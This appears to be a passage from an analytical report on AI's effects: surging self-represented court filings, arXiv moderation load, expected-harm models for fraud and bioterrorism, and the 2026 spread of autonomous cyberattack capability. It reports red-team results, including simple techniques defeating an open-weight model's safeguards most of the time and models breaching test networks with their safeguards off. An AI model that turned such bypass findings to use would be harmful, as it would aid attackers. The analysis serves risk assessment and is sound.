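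Visible AI writing probably can't explain the whole surge. Cohen-Sasson reports that self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 6,423 cases a quarter after ChatGPT's release, up from 4,152, so about 35% of the later cases were additional. Even if nobody would otherwise have filed the extra complaints written in an AI style, they would explain less than half of the growth. The comparison is rough because the complaints come from only two categories. The rest of the growth could come from people who used AI without leaving signs of it, for example to learn that they had a claim, or from causes unrelated to AI.

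Economic hardship is one possible explanation for the rise in self-represented filings. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts notes that these filings also rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the Great Recession. Georgetown Law reports a 42% rise between 2008 and 2012. Both are well below the recent rise of 79% over the long-term average. People who end up in court after falling behind on debts are also usually defendants, but the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly.

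Georgetown Law's political explanation fits the plaintiffs better. In 2025, federal agencies dropped many cases that they would once have brought on the public's behalf, leaving people to sue for themselves. This may have contributed to the jump that year, but the share of self-represented cases had already risen by three percentage points in 2024. AI is probably responsible for a good part of the increase, though neither study can measure how much.

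### Whether these litigants win more often

Self-represented plaintiffs lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to a study cited in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*.

Shah and Levy found little change among cases that ended within 180 days. Judges dismissed 63% of them, up from 60% before, while settlements rose from 20% to 23% and outright losses fell from 19% to 13%. Outright wins stayed below 1%. Georgetown Law says these figures suggest AI may be helping. If so, the help is modest, since dismissals and losses together fell only from 79% to 76% of cases.

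*The New Pro Se* found that complaints that looked AI-written were dismissed more often than others from the same period (61.1% compared with 53.6%) and more often ended before the defendant answered. Their win rate was also lower, at 6.4% compared with 8.4%, but that reflects only about three wins in 47 judgments, too few for a useful comparison.

This doesn't show that AI made anyone's case weaker. A larger share of the AI-style complaints came from people who had not appeared in the data before (79.4%, compared with 70.2% of the other complaints), and beginners may do worse with or without AI. The other complaints must also include some that people wrote with AI and then reworded.

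More people can get something from going to court even if the success rate stays the same. Settlements within 180 days rose from roughly 390 a quarter to over 900, and dismissals from roughly 1,200 to over 2,500. If the increase came from people who sued only because they had AI, several hundred of them a quarter gained a settlement, though the figures don't include what the settlements were worth. More than a thousand others a quarter spent time and perhaps a filing fee on a case that was dismissed.

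### Invented citations

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and language models sometimes make up decisions that look real. In the best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge penalised two lawyers in 2023 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material. Most concern people representing themselves, who often cannot tell real precedents from invented ones.

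The number comes from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris. The database tracks legal decisions, so it would not include an invented case that nobody noticed (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

Recorded cases of false AI citations are also rising in Britain. Barrister Matthew Lee's *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026) listed 76 confirmed or suspected cases at the start of September, and his tracker reached 100 eight weeks later. Some of the increase may reflect judges and opponents checking more carefully. Professionals make the same mistake. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes a barrister who, in a $21 million dispute between two oil companies, relied on a ruling that AI had invented.

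Some counts also include cases where nobody established that AI was to blame. In December 2026, Nebraska's Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a lawyer's brief, removed them and the arguments that depended on them, and referred the lawyer for possible discipline. She denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief, and the court did not decide where the citations came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that a tracker of AI failures listed the case anyway.

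Most American federal district courts now require lawyers to certify whether they used AI in a filing. Judges have fewer ways to influence people representing themselves, who have no licence to lose. Free tools from the Free Law Project, a nonprofit, can help both groups by checking citations against real court records. These tools can detect citations to cases that don't exist, but not whether a real case is irrelevant or hurts the person citing it.

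AI-style complaints can also take longer to check because they contain more legal citations. Among complaints written without a court form, AI-style ones had 6.0 citations per 1,000 words, while the rest had 4.4. At those rates, a 5,000-word complaint would have 30 citations instead of 22, and the judge and the opposing lawyer may need to look up each one.

### Access to justice and the burden on courts

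Georgetown Law argues that calling these filings a burden blames people for using the only help they can afford. A person with a sound claim and no lawyer has a right to be heard, even if the complaint takes a judge longer to read. Lawyers also add to the load. By Shah and Levy's count, self-represented cases account for 59% of the growth in federal civil filings since the years before ChatGPT, and cases with lawyers account for the other 41%.

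Better-off people account for more of the growth in self-represented plaintiffs than poor people do. People who can't afford the $405 filing fee can ask the court to waive it, and the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Because there were so many more plaintiffs, the number with a waiver still rose by about 30%. Poor people therefore also seem to be getting into court more often.

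More filings also mean more work for courts and opposing parties. Only Congress can add federal judges, and it last expanded their number substantially in 1990. Courts cannot refuse cases, judges have to read self-represented filings generously, and under interim guidance, they cannot draft opinions with AI. Opponents have to respond, and a defendant may pay a lawyer for weeks of work on a case that the judge then dismisses. Shah and Levy fear an arms race in which both sides file more documents without settling more disputes. They expect the effect to be larger in state and local courts, which handle over 90% of civil cases and have simpler rules, but they have not yet measured it there.

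### arXiv and the arithmetic of reviewing

arXiv is a free online archive where researchers post papers, mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science, usually before a journal has reviewed them. Volunteer moderators check that each paper belongs there and meets basic scholarly standards. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's own statement on the subject, gives 9,869 submissions for September 2016, 20,569 for September 2024 and 40,363 for September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. The September 2026 submissions also led to almost 9,000 support requests.

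Many of the AI-style complaints in the courts came from apparent newcomers. Boboris describes a sharp rise in submissions per author at arXiv and similar archives. Most of these authors presumably have research training, and AI lets them write more. arXiv allows AI as a tool if authors disclose it, but objects to thin papers, single studies split into several articles, and dense AI-written text.

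An archive's moderation queue can grow even if none of the papers is bad. Suppose 100 researchers each spend 20 hours a month writing, which is enough for one paper, and moderators have 120 hours a month to review papers at an hour each. If AI cuts the writing time to two hours per paper, each researcher has time to write ten papers a month but only enough good results for two. If they each submit two, moderators receive 200 papers a month and the queue grows by 80.

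| Each month | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to write a paper | 20 | 2 |
| Papers submitted | 100 | 200 |
| Moderator hours needed | 100 | 200 |
| Moderator hours available | 120 | 120 |
| Papers added to the queue | 0 | 80 |

After six months, 480 papers are waiting, which is four months of work for the moderators. To fix this, they need more hours, faster checks or fewer submissions. Catching cheats wouldn't help, because every paper is honest and worth posting.

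On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a calendar month and three papers under consideration at once. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Even so, Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4% more than in September. Because October is a day longer, the daily rate rose by only about 1%.

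One month is too little to judge the policy, and total submissions may be the wrong measure. In the example, a cap of two papers changes nothing because nobody submits more than two. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says a small share of authors takes up much of the moderators' time with low-quality papers (quoted in Gault, 2026). The cap could stop those authors from sending ten papers each while thousands of others go from one paper to two. Only a count by author would show whether that happened.

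### Remedies and the people they shut out

A cap on how many papers each person can submit is easy to enforce because nobody has to decide whether a paper was written with AI. Lindebaum (2026), in *Journals should cap each author’s submissions*, favours such limits for journals because editors can't enforce a ban on AI. But Avasthi (2026) argues that arXiv's cap mostly hurts the wrong people, such as a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work or a student posting thesis chapters. Rejected papers count towards the limit, which discourages authors from submitting unusual papers that might be rejected. The cap also applies only to whoever submits the paper, so co-authors can take turns. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do this, and a business that sells fake papers could do the same.

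A cap on filings per person would do little to slow the growth in court filings, because so much of it seems to come from people filing for the first time.

Checks on identity and standing exclude outsiders as well as fraudsters. Since January 2026, first-time submitters to arXiv have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field, where a university email address used to be enough (Library Learning Space, 2026). This is a much larger obstacle for someone working alone than for a doctoral student whose supervisor posts there regularly. The endorsement rule also doesn't stop established authors from submitting too much. arXiv now requires an English version of each paper too, partly because moderators can't assess papers in languages they don't read. Physics Today reports that the English requirement drew record opposition, though AI translation has presumably made it easier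 to meet.

Archives can also refuse whole types of paper. *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that arXiv's computer science section would take review articles and position papers only after peer review, which may delay the sharing of a good survey by months. SocArXiv, a social science archive, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Philip Cohen (2026), says the pause was meant to relieve moderators and give them time to write a policy.

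Punishing individual offenders is fairer in principle, but it requires identifying them. In May 2026, arXiv announced one-year bans for authors who submit careless AI-generated work. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) reports doubts that arXiv's staff could apply the rule to so many papers.

Fees would discourage people from submitting work they don't value much, and could pay for more reviewers. They would also exclude researchers without grants and people with good claims but little money. Waivers help the poorest, but not those just above the income limit. Self-represented filings in federal courts nearly doubled despite a $405 fee, which suggests that a moderate fee doesn't stop a surge.

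Of these remedies, only AI-assisted review reduces the work of checking. Avasthi wants software to check whether a paper's statistics match its data, and faster processing for authors who attach their data, code and records. Researchers with confidential data would then wait longer, as might theorists with no data to attach. Shah and Levy suggest letting judges use AI, or sending simple cases to lower-ranking judges. Mistakes matter more in court because a wrongly dismissed plaintiff may have nowhere else to go, whereas researchers can submit a rejected paper to another archive.

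In the example, software that halves the time per paper would let the moderators handle all 200 submissions in 100 hours. If each researcher then submitted a third paper, the moderators would need 150 hours, and the queue would start growing again.

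## Estimating harm when many people gain a capability

Courts and archives can count the documents they receive. It is harder to estimate the harm that follows when a dangerous ability spreads, because trials measure what volunteers can do, and hardly any volunteers would ever do it for real. Researchers get from one to the other by multiplying a chain of factors:

people with access × share with harmful intent × share of those who attempt it × chance of success × damage per success = expected harm

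Expected harm is an average, so a 1% yearly chance of an event that kills a million people counts as 10,000 expected deaths a year, even though in most years nobody dies.

### Attempts and successes

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe one kind of online fraud over a year, in a country where 100 million people have internet access and one in 10,000 of them would be willing to commit it.

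| | Internet only | AI raises success | AI also raises attempts | Defenders improve too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing people | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share who attempt it | 2% | 2% | 6% | 6% |
| Attempts | 200 | 200 | 600 | 600 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 15% | 15% | 7.5% |
| Successes | 10 | 30 | 90 | 45 |
| Damage at $20,000 each | $200,000 | $600,000 | $1.8 million | $900,000 |

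A trial could detect that AI triples the chance of success, but it would miss a threefold rise in attempts, because researchers recruit the participants and pay them to try. Outside a trial, people may attempt something because AI cuts the work from a month to an evening, or because they have heard that AI helps, even if it doesn't.

The factors also depend on each other, so multiplying averages can mislead. People who want to do harm may be less competent than the volunteers in a trial, or more persistent. Success also requires not getting caught, which a test of technical skill would not measure. *AI and Bomb Plots*, from the AI policy nonprofit GovAI, reports that police foil a large share of terrorist bomb plots. It points out that AI could make plotters harder to detect, for example by answering questions they would otherwise have to ask other terrorists.

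### A model of one biological threat

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, applied a chain like this to individuals or very small groups who try to cause an epidemic. He asked what would happen if AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a known virus, and also helped people plan an attack. The arrows show his estimates before and after these changes. The last row is calculated from the rows above it.

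| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number worldwide with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would also overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts a year per million capable people | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Share of the total risk | 74% → 21% | 19% → 60% | 6% → 18% |

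Righetti gives a released virus a 20% chance of starting an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people and assumes such an epidemic would kill 2.5 million on average. The yearly chance of an epidemic from this kind of attack then rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

The number of capable people grows elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk grows only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people come from groups that Righetti considers less likely to try. He also assumes that attempts per capable person double outside the PhD group, because people who know that AI improves their chances will be more willing to try. Without that assumption, the risk would grow about fourfold.

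Intent is the hardest factor to estimate. When Righetti surveyed experts and forecasters, their answers for graduates ranged from about 0.01 to 100 attempts a year per million people. He relied more on historical cases, but public records may omit many failed or abandoned plots. His 90% range for the yearly risk with AI is therefore wide, from 0.15% to 13%. Eleven reviewers gave similar medians, with the risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. But they had already read his estimates in a draft, so their agreement adds less support than independent estimates would.

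### Forecasts before and after the laboratory trial

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results of Active Site's trial of novices in the laboratory, and then asked how the results changed their view of the risk. They were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports their answers.

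| Median forecast of the share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists overestimated novices the most, with or without AI. With only 17 of them, this may not hold for virologists in general.

Participants also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, meaning one with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's results. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. They had also seen each other's forecasts by then, so the trial may not explain the whole change.

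Parry and colleagues then asked about a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models. The median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of people again succeeded with AI, 0.7% if 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and 1.3% if half the participants succeeded.

A fivefold gain in skill therefore little more than doubled the estimated risk. One reason is that "human-caused" covers laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks, and some attackers would be trained scientists or governments. If novices account for 0.1 of the 0.3 percentage points, multiplying their share by five and adding the unchanged 0.2 gives 0.7%. Multiplying their share by ten instead gives 1.2%, close to the forecast for a 50% success rate. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, but their answers are consistent with about a third of the 0.3% risk depending on what novices can do in a laboratory.

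They may also have doubted that success in a supplied laboratory would carry over to a secret one. People who need AI to pass the laboratory stage could also be more likely to fail at a later stage than people who pass without it.

The forecasts are not entirely consistent. Before the trial, the median participant expected 27% of people with AI to succeed and put the outbreak risk at 0.3%. When later asked to suppose that 25% had succeeded, the median participant put the risk at 0.7%. Participants may have reacted to the larger gap between the groups in the hypothetical trial, or to the speed of improvement it would imply.

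Most forecasters don't expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for people with AI was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. Parry and colleagues note that AI has improved faster on benchmarks than most forecasters expected, so these figures could be too low.

An earlier survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, linked the risk to what models can do rather than to what novices achieve with them. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% when experts assumed that AI had several new abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

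### Many novices or a few trained people

Biosecurity researchers disagree about which people to test. The argument for testing novices is that there are far more of them than experts. Suppose one person in a million would commit mass murder given the means. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but 0.2 among 200,000 biology PhDs. Novices would then be the larger threat unless a PhD were more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice.

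That ratio is less extreme than it sounds, because an untrained person's chance of success may be close to zero. The two groups may also differ in intent. The FBI suspected an anthrax researcher of the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, and Righetti assumes that capable PhDs are 30 times as likely to try as capable people without a science degree. With that adjustment, a PhD would only need to be 50 times as likely to succeed.

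*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models attacks that require a chain of steps. It finds that a powerful attacker is the more likely culprit when the chain is long, but that weaker attackers quickly become the more likely culprits as steps are removed. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 weak attackers each have a 10% chance of passing any step, while one strong attacker has a 90% chance. With five steps, the weak attackers together can expect 0.01 successes and the strong one 0.59. With two steps, the weak attackers can expect 10 successes and the strong one 0.81. When steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits what people can do.

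Righetti's estimates show the same shift. People with PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk before AI improves and about a fifth afterwards. Novices and people with general science degrees could therefore become the larger threat, even if specialists are the larger threat now.

The best argument for testing trained people is that they should benefit from a better model before novices do, because they know what to ask and can spot some of the errors. A company that waited for novices to succeed in a trial would learn about the danger late. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, while specialists mostly gain speed and breadth. There is little direct evidence. In OpenAI's 2024 test of GPT-4 on planning a biological threat, 50 experts gained 0.88 points in accuracy on a ten-point scale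 and 50 students gained 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report that accompanied the model, describes a test of biologists with doctorates but no weapons background. They had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory plan for making a virus that is difficult to make but that scientists had already described. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the work. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these failures, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet, but nobody in any group produced a complete plan.

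A plan with four fatal mistakes fails, as does one with seven, so the improvement may not have brought anyone closer to a working virus. But a further improvement of the same size could matter a great deal. If the 18 possible fatal mistakes were equally likely and independent, about one plan in 140 would have none when the average was 4.3. At an average of 1.8, the level Anthropic had set as notable, about one in seven would have none. Real mistakes probably cluster in the weaker plans, so plans with no fatal mistakes would be more common than this at either average.

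The model working alone averaged 4.0 failures over five runs, so the biologists don't seem to have added much to its plans. Specialists did better in a separate exercise, where they could consistently devise largely feasible catastrophic scenarios. Anthropic concluded that the model was a "force-multiplier" for abilities people already had. Several specialists thought it helped most where the user knew least, but one warned that people may fail to notice errors outside their own field.

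Anthropic has since become less confident that its models fall short. It judged that the later Mythos 5 could, without safeguards, significantly help well-resourced attackers. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* says the company already treats several models as able to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with known weapons, and now focuses on whether models can speed up or replace experts. No published laboratory trial has yet confirmed that novices can turn such help into results.

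Both sides of this dispute may be considering too few kinds of attacker. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson's warning that the focus on lone individuals leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

### Risk compared with what

*Marginal risk* is the risk that a model adds to what would exist without it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the American think tank CSIS, pictures this as a ladder on which every attacker already has some rungs and AI supplies others. CSIS recommends asking how a model changes a plausible route to harm, not just which tasks it can do.

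The estimated uplift depends on what the model is compared with. The laboratory trial compared AI with the ordinary internet. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead describes a trial that tested whether the company's new model, Beam, helped novices plan a biological attack more than the existing Chinese model Kimi K3 did. Reflection concluded that neither model offered material uplift, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a small sample with one large outlier.

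Comparing a new model's risk with that of existing models makes sense when attackers could use those models instead. But if every developer judges risk this way, the total can grow without any of them exceeding a limit. If each of ten new models adds 10% to the risk that existed before its release, together they multiply the original risk by about 2.6. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls this a "boiling frog" effect. It also warns that one company's decision to weaken its safeguards could lead many others to do the same at once.

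Attackers also choose between methods. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* argues that AI also makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier, so it doesn't yet give attackers much reason to switch to biology. If someone does switch, the harm AI adds is the harm from the new attack minus the harm from the one they would otherwise have carried out.

### Frequent harms and rare disasters

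The harm from fraud and computer intrusions accumulates over many incidents. Estimates of the damage from cybercrime run to hundreds of billions of dollars. If the total were $300 billion, a 1% rise would cost another $3 billion, even if no single attack made the news.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack using the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage. In seven of the nine models, the AI of the time raised the expected harm. All four factors contributed to the increase, and neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently benefited more. The estimates came from nine human experts for one model and, at scale, from language models simulating experts. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

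Ordinary terrorism falls between these frequent harms and a rare epidemic. Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI could help attackers avoid the incompetence and poor logistics that make many attacks fail. It compares the Boston Marathon bombing, which it says killed 5 people, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168. If AI made even a few attacks that much deadlier, more people would die even without any new kind of weapon.

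A few extreme events may account for most of the expected harm from biological weapons. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites estimates that an attack with biological or chemical weapons becomes about three times less likely for each tenfold increase in deaths. Ten times the deaths at a third of the probability means about three times the expected deaths, so the largest attacks dominate the total despite being very rare. The estimate of expected harm therefore depends on how far this pattern continues as death tolls rise, and there are almost no cases to check that against.

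Estimates of frequent harms can also be corrected much faster than estimates of rare ones. A bank that suffers thousands of frauds a year would notice a doubling within weeks. But if the yearly risk of a huge outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, the chance of a decade without one would fall only from 97% to 93%, so ten years without a huge outbreak would be almost no evidence about which figure was right.

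Defenders can lower an attack's chance of success or limit the damage it does. In the invented fraud example, they halved the success rate, but damage was still four and a half times what it had been before AI. To cancel the increase, they would have to stop eight of every nine frauds that would otherwise have succeeded. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* points out that attacks may multiply when they become very profitable, and that victims who lose a lot of money spend more on defence. A chain with fixed factors leaves out both reactions.

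BlueDot's *Enhancing Biosecurity with AI Agents* observes that far more people work on biosecurity than on bioterrorism, and suggests that AI assistants for those scientists could speed up protection against pandemics. The same tools would help against natural outbreaks, a benefit that a model of deliberate attacks leaves out. But an attacker needs to succeed only once. Defenders also can't wait, as a bank can, to see where losses occur before deciding where to spend. They have to develop vaccines and set up monitoring before the first attack.

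## How fast frontier capability reaches the public, and the case for and against restricting it

The time defenders have to prepare before the first attack depends on how quickly a new ability spreads beyond the developer that first had it. In 2026, the ability to find software flaws and write code to exploit them spread openly enough to track almost month by month.

### From fifty organisations to anyone

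When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners that could use it, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage.

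Anthropic said the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic expected people with worse intentions to have the same ability before long, and wanted defenders to repair as much as possible first. It hoped eventually to release models of this strength widely, but it first needed better safeguards to block the most dangerous outputs, and planned to try new ones on a less capable model.

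| Date in 2026 | Event | Who gained access |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Anthropic expands the project | About 150 more organisations |
| August | The Chinese company Z.ai releases GLM-5.3, an open-weight model | Anyone |
| 6 October | Anthropic expands its programme for verified users | Security professionals who qualify |
| 4 November | Moonshot AI, also Chinese, publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Anyone |
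| Mid-November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | The public, with safeguards |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview in cyberattack tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) by the end of the spring. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that cyberattack skill is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and independent work. A developer therefore can't easily leave this skill out of a better model. It can withhold the whole model, or release it and try to block harmful uses.

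GLM-5.3 reached the public four to five months after the April announcement. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that, like Mythos Preview, the model can build complete attacks by itself. In simulated tests, simple techniques defeated its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but did not work against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits from the comparison. However, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also described GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity.

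The price fell too. Once Glasswing members had used up their free usage, Anthropic charged them $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists that model's October prices as $2 and $10. This is the access effect described at the start, although the two models may need different numbers of tokens for the same job.

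### The December test

In April, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended company network that AISI had simulated. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

AISI then built harder networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the results for the hardest, Zero Energy. This network has stronger security controls, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it took five months to design, build and secure, with help from a security company. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected it to hold out for a lot longer.

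| Model | Successful runs, out of those completed | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs would be unlikely if the true success rate on this network were below about 78%. The results are much weaker evidence about other networks, because every run attacked the same one. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

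Tests on other targets show a large improvement but a lower success rate. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges that use real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any at the top difficulty level.

OpenAI rates both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, and AISI said its results supported that rating. Under OpenAI's criteria, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High".

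### What public users get

AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards off and used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards on, as they are for the public. The tests therefore measure what the models can do without safeguards, which matters if someone steals a model or defeats its safeguards, but not how far an ordinary subscriber would get.

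OpenAI trains the models it offers subscribers to refuse forbidden requests, and it monitors how people use them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. Someone who keeps trying has a better than 8.5% chance of eventually getting through. But OpenAI also watches for patterns across conversations and refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky, so repeated attempts may leave the person with less help than before.

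Most of the public does not have these models in chat, because in October OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra only to Pro subscribers. Security professionals can apply for fuller access. Since 6 October, Anthropic has offered three levels of verified access to its most capable models, with filters that block less. By December, how much help a person could get with a computer intrusion depended on the model's ability, what they paid, whether a company had checked who they were, and whether they were willing to use an open-weight model.

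### How far behind open-weight models are

People do not need approval to download an open-weight model, so a restriction can keep an ability from the public only until open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Estimates of how long that takes range from two to ten months.

The figure of about three months comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. The first publicly available closed model to score at least that much was Claude Fable 5.1, released 93 days earlier.

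Those 93 days include the 29 since Moonshot published Kimi's weights. This kind of lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Closed models were the only ones at this level for 64 days, which is the more useful figure for anyone planning to use the gap to prepare. Raschka's figures for other major open-weight models range from 71 days for Llama 3.1 to 175 for Amazon's Ergo, measured from the day their weights came out.

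The research group Epoch AI found a longer lag in cybersecurity. Its main index combines many benchmarks into a single score, and a second version covers only cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the cybersecurity index in October, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier.

| Source | Subject | Open-weight models | Lag |
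|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |

Part of the difference between three months and six or seven comes from timing. Epoch AI published its cybersecurity figure on 16 October (*Open-weight models*), before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, so the two estimates concern different models. They also use different indexes. Raschka left out closed models that the public could not use, and including them could only have left his lag the same or made it longer.

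The lag also depends on the subject. Epoch AI measured a general lag of four months, two or three months shorter than its lag for cybersecurity, though it made the two measurements five months apart. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a more direct example. In October, Artificial Analysis gave it a general score of 55, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 53. But AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that it did not complete AISI's hardest network. On three other new networks, it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. That puts it four or five months behind in cybersecurity, counting from June to the release of its weights.

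Public benchmarks may also make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to public questions but not to private ones.

AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag in cybersecurity had been six to ten months through most of 2025, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Even if the lag held steady, the public's abilities would grow because the closed models keep improving. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives AISI's February estimate that the length of security tasks leading models can reliably complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that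 rate, closed models would handle tasks about 2.6 times as long as open-weight models six and a half months behind could, and the open-weight models would reach that length six and a half months later. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one should match GPT-6 Astra between about February and May 2027.

### Letting defenders go first

Supporters of staged access argue that it matters who gets a model first, because a model that can find flaws for defenders to repair can also find them for attackers to exploit. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. This early work helps most if attackers' models later find the same flaws. That is plausible because models of similar strength probably find similar flaws, though a stronger model will find others.

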